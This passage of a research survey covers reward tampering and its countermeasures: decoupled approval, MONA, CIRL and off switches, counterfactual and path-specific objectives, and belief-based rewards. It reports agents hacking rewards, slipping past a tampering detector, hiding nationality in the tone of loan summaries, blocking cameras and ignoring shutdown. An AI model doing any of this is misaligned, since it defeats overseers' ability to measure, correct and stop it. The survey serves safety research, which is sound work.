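A small example shows the cancellation at work. The agent can work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The policy has a single parameter that raises the probability of tampering, and that probability is currently one half. Each rating is then multiplied by +½ if the query was "tamper" and by −½ if it was "work":

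| Action taken | Query | Rating received | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | +5 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 + 10 = 11 | −5.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, away from tampering. In ordinary approval learning, the query is always the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur and the average push is +2.25, towards tampering.

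The cancellation fails if tampering raises some ratings more than others. Uesato and colleagues are most concerned about self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating only for queries about themselves. In the example, the second row would then have a rating of 1 and a push of −0.5, and the average would become +1. If the policy tampers with probability p, the average push is

p(1 − p)(10p − 1),

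which is negative as long as p is below 10%. The agent has to draw the same rare action twice for the corruption to pay, so a policy that seldom tampers will learn to do so even less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this holds in general but leave the proof to later work.

The rock tile on the grid also violates the assumption. If the supervisor's ratings were computed from the tiles, flipping that tile would raise the ratings for pushing rocks into the goal area without changing the ratings for diamonds. Decoupling would then not prevent the agent from learning to collect rocks.

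With Q-learning, independent draws aren't quite enough even when the corruption is uniform, because the policy changes during training. While the policy favours tampering, both the action and the query are usually "tamper", so most of the inflated ratings go to the estimate for tampering. Weighting each update in inverse proportion to the probability of its query corrects for this. Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on a two-action problem like the one above. With the correction, the agent ranked the approved action first more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval.

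### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect, so they can't be used to test whether the agent tampers with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world without such a channel. All feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in the world. The main type consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number. To send a rating or reward, the feedback provider moves one of them, the offset block. The agent can push or throw both blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other one, the base block, corrupts all later readings.

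Kumar and colleagues also separate evaluation from training, which usually rely on the same reward. They measure how well the agent did the task with a true reward function that the agent cannot influence. The agent learns only from the feedback in the registers, and the designer may choose what that feedback is. They intend REALab for testing agent designs before anyone uses them where tampering is possible.

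In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Picking up the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

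| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rewards in the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Ratings of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Ratings of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
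| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Ratings of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard with secure rewards | True rewards, outside the register | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into them by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. The Q-learning version tampered somewhat more often, and did so in 19% of episodes without the correction for query probabilities.

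Approval agents without decoupling already showed most of the improvement over the standard agent. An agent that maximizes only its current approval has no reason to look for a register. The agents without decoupling gathered apples until they came across a register, threw a block to get a high rating, and went back to the apples. The comparison with the standard agent isn't entirely fair, because the approval agents' ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. The experiment tests whether agents misuse good feedback but doesn't show whether anyone could supply it.

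Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognizing tampering, and the network that supplied the ratings wasn't designed to penalize it. This matters because an agent can learn to evade detection. The tampering detector had caught every tampering episode of a previously unseen standard agent, but an agent trained against it learned to shift each block slightly, in turn, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

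In a second REALab task, the standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and the approval agents in 1% to 3%, whether or not they used decoupling. The network that rated the actions in that task had learned to avoid tampering. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random environments with ten states each. The decoupled policy gradient earned more than 80% of the approver's true return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%. The REALab results come from only two training runs per agent. For the approval agents, each run took roughly 100 million steps, which is far more feedback than people could give.

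To replace the network with people, a designer would need supervisors who can rate any action the policy might choose in the current state. The supervisors would have to foresee the long-term effects of actions they never see, which may be harder than judging what the agent did. Their ratings would have to be accurate, and any influence the agent has on the ratings would have to affect all of them about equally.

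### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the idea of maximizing only the current approval to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses its action a in state s to maximize the immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only one whose every step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

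MONA targets reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action earns no improper reward itself but lets a later action earn it. Using the path criterion for causal influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues show that an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent may have an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by arranging to mislead the overseer later.

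Unlike decoupled approval, MONA normally uses ratings of the action that the agent takes. The ordinary approval agents in REALab, which tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes, also use such ratings. MONA separates the feedback from the action's consequences by having the overseer predict them instead of waiting to see them.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first test, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. The reward depended on how many of the model's own tests the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that bad code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set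 of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on the separate tests. Both methods received the same feedback, and the pattern held across ten training runs of each. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

The second test concerned loan applications. The model summarized an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the right decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale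 of 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and the swap did not affect its performance.

The first model may not have learned from the monitor to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

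The third test, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to reward tampering. On a small grid, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it gets more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole, unless this takes at least 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. The MONA agent's approval came from the values of a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to these values, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a planning horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

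In a fourth environment, two agents bid in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but it didn't, so the environment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

### What the overseer may know

MONA agents usually earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because they can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. How much performance suffers depends on the overseer. If r_A equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In early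 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that looks up each expected answer instead of computing it. The designer has to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm in any one of them, which may be difficult with a very capable agent.

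The source of the approval matters most, because trying to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking them against what happens can bring back the behavior the approval was meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to hide the nationality in its summaries again, because the frozen copy picked up on their tone and made more accurate decisions.

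They therefore recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. A more cautious overseer could ask only whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out every action in the real world and passes back the rewards recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

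Outside experts can also reintroduce the problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan test sets up a prediction market on how much reward each summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why, and their forecast would teach the model to cheat. A reward predictor causes the same problem when it learns that flipping the rock tile leads to high reward. The overseer has to understand the plan and judge whether the action is a good way to do the task, rather than judge it by the reward it will bring.

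## Inferring the intended reward instead of querying it

An approval agent maximizes the ratings it gets from an overseer, so the design is only as good as those ratings. Another family of designs gives the agent no rating or reward function to maximize. The agent assumes that an intended reward function exists, that it will never observe this function, and that whatever people say or do is evidence about it. If the agent falsifies the evidence, the intended reward function stays the same and the agent knows less about what it should do.

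Everitt and Hutter call the simplest version direct learning. Let Θ* be the parameter of the intended reward function. The designer supplies a prior P(Θ*), which gives the probability of each value before any feedback, and a likelihood P(D | S, Θ*), which gives the probability of receiving feedback D in state S if Θ* were the true value. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(Θ* | feedback so far) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(D₁ | S₁, Θ*) × … × P(D_k | S_k, Θ*).

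At time k, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ*) + … + R(S_m; Θ*),

averaging over its uncertainty about Θ* as well as about future states. A current-reward-function agent maximizes the same sum with Θ_k in place of Θ*. It can look up Θ_k, whereas the direct learner has to infer Θ*.

The best-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour.

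### One expert and one fool

Suppose the user wants either diamonds or rocks, with equal prior probability. The agent can take 20 actions and gets a reward of 1 each time it gathers the right kind of object. Attempts to gather a rock always succeed, but attempts to gather a diamond succeed a quarter of the time. The agent can also use an action to ask one of two informants what the user wants. The expert names the right object 90% of the time, and the fool always says "rock".

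| Answer | Probability if the user wants diamonds | Probability if the user wants rocks | Belief in diamonds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says "diamond" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expert says "rock" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fool says "rock" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent asks nobody and gathers rocks, its expected reward is 20 × 0.5 = 10. If it asks the expert once, it will gather diamonds after one answer (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 per action) and rocks after the other (0.9 per action). The average is 0.5625 per action, or about 10.7 over the remaining 19 actions. Asking the fool wastes an action and lowers the expected reward to 9.5. An agent that maximized reward according to the latest answer would ask the fool and collect 19.

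Rocks are easier to gather, so the direct learner would expect more reward if it were sure that the user wanted rocks. But it can't plan to become surer. The expert's two answers are equally likely beforehand and lead to beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5, the belief it started with. This holds for any source of feedback d and any value θ of the parameter:

Σ P(d) P(θ | d) = Σ P(d | θ) P(θ) = P(θ),

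where both sums run over the possible answers. Whatever the agent does to influence the feedback, it already takes its own influence into account when it interprets the result. It can choose how much it will learn, but not in which direction.

Everitt and Hutter conclude that a direct learner's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative about Θ*. They make the same three assumptions about the feedback (that it is private, uninformative and state-based) as they make about the reward parameter for current-reward-function agents. On the 2021 grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible, whereas a TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek it out.

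### Where the likelihood comes from

The direct learner still has to evaluate R(S; θ) for every candidate θ, so it needs query access to all the candidates. It also needs a likelihood, which relates feedback to which candidate is right. The designer has to specify this likelihood. An agent can learn how rocks move by pushing them and watching, but it can't learn the likelihood this way because it never observes Θ*. Its records contain who said what, but not whether the speaker was right. For example, an expert who always tells the truth to an agent whose user wants diamonds produces the same record as an expert who always lies to an agent whose user wants rocks.

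In CIRL, the designer can base the agent's inference about the reward on an assumption about how people act. A common choice is that a person with reward parameter θ takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a; θ)), where Q(a; θ) is the value of the action under θ and β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. Under this assumption, someone who carries a diamond to the goal area probably wants diamonds there. But the formula assumes that nobody has manipulated the person. If the agent had persuaded the user to carry a rock, an agent using this formula would still treat that action as evidence of what the user wants.

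A wrong likelihood can do damage even when the agent doesn't plan to deceive itself. Suppose the designer in the example gives the fool the same 90% reliability as the expert. The agent then has no reason to prefer either informant, so it may ask whichever is nearer. If it asks the fool, its belief in diamonds drops to 0.1. If it asks both and the expert says "diamond", the two answers cancel out and its belief returns to 0.5. It then gathers rocks, because 0.5 per action is more than 0.125, and earns nothing if the user wanted diamonds. The agent never expected to shift its belief in either direction, but that guarantee rests on its model of the informants, which is wrong.

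### A sign error and an ignored off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, argued that an agent that knows its estimate of utility may be wrong has an incentive to let a person switch it off, since the person's decision is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a single programming error can remove this incentive.

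In Carey's game, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action yields a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The safe action yields 1. The person recommends an action, and the agent decides whether to take it. In 10% of cases, the agent's copy of the reward formula has a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. The agent doesn't know this can happen.

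The faulty agent always takes the risky action, because it expects at least 2 whatever θ is. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50, and this contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average can be at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, however well the person plays. Adding an off switch after the first move doesn't help, because the faulty agent still expects to gain by continuing, so it ignores the instruction to stop.

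The error in the reward formula also makes the likelihood wrong. The agent assumes that the person nearly always recommends the best action and otherwise picks at random. Under the faulty formula, the risky action is best for both values of θ, so the agent can only interpret a recommendation to play safe as a random pick. That recommendation is equally probable under both values, so the agent learns nothing about θ from it. Carey adds that, with trivial changes to the game, a wrong prior would cause the same problems.

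If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to obey the off switch, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can go around the place where the switch works, it does, and the average becomes negative again. Carey argues more broadly that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, so the switch should depend on one small piece of verified code and not on the entire prior and reward formula being correct.

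### Correcting the learning process

Everitt and Hutter cite Carey's example and reply that designers can make the agent indifferent to corrections of the likelihood. They treat the likelihood as something that can change over time, like the reward parameter on the grid. The agent plans as if it would always interpret feedback as it does now, so it has no reason to prevent a change, just like a TI-ignoring agent. If inference goes wrong, the user can replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

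The reply is good, but it secures only weak corrigibility for the likelihood, so small incentives can determine whether a correction reaches the agent. Carey found a similar weakness in a different kind of indifference, which gives the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This scheme works if avoiding the shutdown switch reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

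### Learning processes the agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general test for whether an agent can manipulate what it learns about its reward. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R, given a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning facts about the environment μ:

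P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. A direct learner satisfies this because Θ* is a fact about its environment. A weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*, meaning that the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over its uncertainty, doesn't depend on its policy. If the average does depend on the policy, the agent can rig the process. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to Everitt and Hutter's incentive for feedback tampering.

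In the paper's running example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but not on what, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward function, so the child can rig the process. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then one half whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks.

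Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded when its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions for the two sides. Each remains equally likely, so the average reward function is unchanged, but the agent is now rewarded when its opponent wins. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

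Rigging can make an agent choose a plan that is worse than another under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better whether the right career was banker or doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses such a plan. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy chooses one.

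Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process may be influenceable, but if the set of possible environments is large enough, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function, and hence the same best behaviour. This equivalent process can be odd. For the two independent parents, it includes a world in which the right reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. Meeting the formal condition therefore rules out steering but doesn't show that the agent is learning what anyone intended.

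### The reward function that would have resulted

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, somebody writes down a reward function and puts it in an envelope. An agent told to maximize what the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize what the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by rewriting the contents.

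In general, the designer picks a fixed safe policy, and the agent maximizes the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if it had followed that policy from the start. Everitt and Hutter evaluate a plan in four steps:

1. The agent predicts the states and feedback that the plan would lead to.
2. It uses them, along with what it has already observed, to infer what feedback it would have received under the safe policy.
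3. It trains an ordinary reward model on this hypothetical feedback.
4. It scores the plan's predicted states with the resulting reward function.

On the grid with an expert and a fool, the safe policy stays in the left half, where only the expert is. An agent that has explored the whole grid knows what each would say, but under the safe policy it would have heard only the expert. It therefore pursues diamonds, as the expert advises, even if it has since spoken to the fool.

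Step 4 still requires query access, though to a reward function that exists only as a prediction. In return, the designer can leave out much of the likelihood. The reward model may take the hypothetical feedback at face value because the safe policy would not have corrupted it. Instead, the design needs:

- A safe policy that exerts little influence on the people giving feedback. Everitt and Hutter suggest training one in an isolated simulation to a reasonable but less than human level of competence.
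- A causal model that can use what happened to infer what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary prediction of the future isn't enough.
- Stable mechanisms, so that people and the environment respond in the same way in the actual and the hypothetical course of events. The agent can then learn from experience how feedback arises.

The safe policy also limits what people can teach the agent. Suppose the agent invents a harmful way of gathering diamonds and the user objects. Under the safe policy, the user would never have seen this method, let alone objected to it, so the agent may ignore the objection. The most important corrections during use are often of this kind.

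Armstrong and colleagues compared ordinary and counterfactual learners on a small grid with two parents, some money (worth 10 to a banker) and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The safe policy was to go to the mother, so they defined the correct career as the one she would name. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary learner | True reward | Counterfactual learner | True reward |
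|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks across the grid to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing it makes the banker's reward function count. In the second, it knows what it would hear and stays away. The counterfactual learner avoids both errors, but it has a full list of the four possible environments, and the definition of correctness exactly matches its safe policy. The experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether anyone could build such a model of real people.

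Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it. To prevent this, designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". That requirement is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep the likelihood open to correction. An agent that ignores possible changes to its learning process has no motive to rig them, but the whole process, including corrections, is then no longer uninfluenceable.

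### Shielding part of the world

The counterfactual design protects the reward function by holding it at the value it would have had without the agent's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this protection to any part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means to its ends. It divides the state into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A part is delicate if designers find it hard to say what they want from it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. A user's political beliefs are one example.

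The agent maximizes only the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through Z. It simulates its plan but replaces Z at each step with the value Z would have taken under some default behaviour. The designer can calculate that value from a trusted policy, estimate it with a rule for how Z normally changes, or freeze Z at its present value. Current-reward-function planning freezes the reward function, and the counterfactual design uses a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues also classify decoupled approval as a special case, in which the default is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

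They illustrate the method with an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts, and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer declares the person's position delicate and freezes it, the agent calculates that the short path would still be blocked after a push, so it takes the long one. If the person is in the river for some other reason, including an accidental push by the agent, the agent takes the short path. With a 10% chance of a random action at each step, its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43, partly because of such accidents.

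A second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them, and Farquhar and colleagues treated those interests as delicate. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it. They did so without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

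Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if Z is stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change Z is unlikely to damage it by accident. A reward program on a separate machine may well be stable, but people's preferences are less clearly so. Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier proposals, including the counterfactual one, rely on the same condition without stating it.

The method also requires a causal model that experiments alone can't provide, except for effects over a single step. An early action changes S, which then affects the reward both directly and through Z. To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter would need the reward to respond to the new value of S while Z responds to the old value in the same run. A simulator can do this, but without one the designer has to add assumptions. The designer must also draw the causal graph and decide which parts of the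 world to shield, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as partly an ethical decision.

### Unwelcome ways of learning

Direct and counterfactual learners both have reasons to seek information about their reward function. Designers generally want this because it leads the agent to repair a broken line of communication with the user or to wait before doing something irreversible. But the agent may also get the information in ways the user would hate. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

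The incentive grows with the length of the task. In the example with the expert, asking once raises the expected reward per remaining action from 0.5 to 0.5625. With 20 actions, the answer is worth about 0.7 after subtracting the action spent on asking. With 1,001 actions, it is worth 62, so the agent would accept any penalty below 62 to get a reluctant expert to talk. If the candidate reward functions mention only rocks and diamonds, none of them penalizes pressuring the expert. The designer would have to include candidates that do, and give them enough weight that the expected penalty exceeds the benefit.

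The same incentive can undermine the argument that an uncertain agent will leave its off switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if an agent can get the information the switch provides from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to stop. The agent's deference then depends on the person remaining its best source of information.

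## What the reward function takes as input

Current-reward-function agents and direct learners score states of the world, but a reward program never receives a state of the world. It receives a camera image, a GPS position or a log file, and computes the reward from that. Everitt and Hutter therefore divide the process in two. An observation function O turns the state into sensor data, and the reward function R turns the data into a number:

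- O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)
- R_t = R(O_t; Θ_t)

Here Θ_t is the reward parameter, as before, and Θ^O_t describes how the sensor data currently relates to the things that matter for the task. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes this relationship outside its intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but keeps the relationship within that range. A self-driving car tampers with its input if it uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stops driving.

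### Why the designer can't hand over both functions

A current-reward-function agent scores every imagined future with its present reward parameter, Θ_k. In principle, the planner could treat the sensors the same way and add up

R(O(S_t; Θ^O_k); Θ_k).

The agent would then score each possible future by what today's camera, with its clean lens, would show in it. Sticking a picture over the lens tomorrow would not raise that score.

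In 2019, Everitt and Hutter explained why they don't propose giving the agent the observation function. The designer can give the agent a copy of the reward program to query, but the observation function is usually very complex and outside the designer's control. For a camera, it consists of the light, the lens and whatever is in front of the lens, rather than a program someone wrote. To supply this function, the designer would need something like a simulator that could render any possible state as a camera that hadn't been tampered with would record it.

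The agent can learn to predict its camera images, but if it has stuck a picture to the lens, it will predict that picture, because that is what the camera will show. To predict what a clean camera would show, the agent would have to separate the condition of the sensors from everything else. Everitt and Hutter warn that there may be no clear boundary between the two, either in the environment or in the agent's model of it.

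Query access to a real reward program therefore lets the agent get the reward for any input. To get the reward for any state, the agent also needs the observation function.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and Hutter's example is another version of the grid, in which the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears on one of the four tiles it sees. The fakes stay in view as the agent walks around, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

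Suppose there is one real diamond and the agent can stand where all four visible tiles belong to the goal area. Once each plan is complete, the reward function gives the following scores per step:

| Plan | Score from the predicted image | Score from the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| Push the real diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Add four fakes and go to the goal area | 4 | 0 |
| Add a fifth fake and go to the goal area | 0 | 0 |

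A current-reward-function agent that applies the function to predicted images uses the middle column, so it adds four fakes. Holding Θ fixed makes no difference, because the plan never changes Θ and the current function already gives 4 for an image of four diamonds.

In this grid, the fakes also make it harder for the agent to find its way, because it relies on the same camera as the reward function. Giving the reward function its own camera would strengthen the incentive to tamper, because the agent could cover that camera and still see.

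Ring and Orseau made the general argument in 2011 with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their reasoning for an agent whose reward is part of what it observes and is at most 1. Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it could earn without using the box. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least p. If it doesn't, it expects at most rp + (1 − p). The box is therefore the better choice once

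p > 1/(2 − r),

which is 0.67 for r = 0.5 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. By exploring, the agent can become almost certain that the box exists, so a high r only delays the decision. Hibbard remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. Query access doesn't weaken them, since an agent that can query its reward program can work out which fake observation would score highest.

### Scoring the whole history

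One could blame the reward function for counting diamonds without checking whether they are real. A function with more information might be able to check. A history-based reward function takes in every action and observation so far:

R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t; Θ_t).

Dewey's observation-utility agents use history-based reward functions. Everitt and Hutter point out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. It gives reward only while the history matches that policy. On the grid with fake diamonds, it would reward only an agent that steps up, then right, pushing the diamond into the goal area, and then stops.

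This function needs no unusual access, because the agent can simulate its own actions and observations and submit them as a query. But a designer who could write it would already know the policy and could program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function has to recognize when the task is done and leave the agent to work out how to do it. For example, it could give no reward for any diamond that appears just after a visit to the tile that makes fakes, but that works only for sources of fakes the designer has foreseen.

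History-based rewards also don't stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function can't penalize anything after it is replaced. To prevent this, the designer would have to combine history-based rewards with current-reward-function planning.

### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about them, not about seeing them. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

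In his design, the agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. The model has internal states z, and the utility of the history is an average over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

One of Hibbard's examples has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They normally cycle through seven configurations, but at each step s has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent observes s and v but not r, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also replace its observations with values it chooses.

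While the agent watches s, it always knows r, because r is the previous value of s. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of r. Under Hibbard's equations, its guess would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps without looking, and little better than chance after several hundred. The agent's model predicts this decline, so the agent doesn't fake its observations. If Hibbard had instead rewarded it for observing that s is true, it would have earned 1 on about four steps in seven by watching and on every step by faking.

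Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter generalize the result with a causal influence diagram. If the reward depends on the state as the agent's model describes it, observations affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence its observations is to make them more informative. On the grid, the model predicts that adding four fakes will leave the goal area empty. A reward function that takes the model's prediction for the goal area as input gives this plan 0 and the honest plan 1.

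This requires the model to keep track of the real diamonds. Training a model to predict images encourages this only if some later image could depend on where those diamonds are. On the grid, a later image could, because a fifth fake clears the agent's view. If tampering lasts, training may no longer encourage the model to track the real diamonds. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that repeatedly improve their own harness, the code that surrounds the model. Each new version inherits the earlier changes, so a change that corrupts a measurement can persist and build up with others.

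Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent rewarded for its beliefs would not deceive itself instead of the camera, because the planner uses its present model to predict the state of the world, not the agent's later beliefs. If the agent considers tampering with its own memory until it believes there are four diamonds in the goal area, that plan scores 0, because the present model predicts that the area will be empty.

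When developers train a policy against a separate learned model of the world, the policy may find plans that work only in the model. Everitt and Hutter respond by treating the policy and the model as one agent. They expect this problem to do less harm than other kinds of tampering, since an agent that is wrong about the world usually achieves little.

### Finding the diamonds in the agent's model

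With belief-based rewards, the agent must still be able to query the reward function, but the function must also be able to interpret the agent's internal state.

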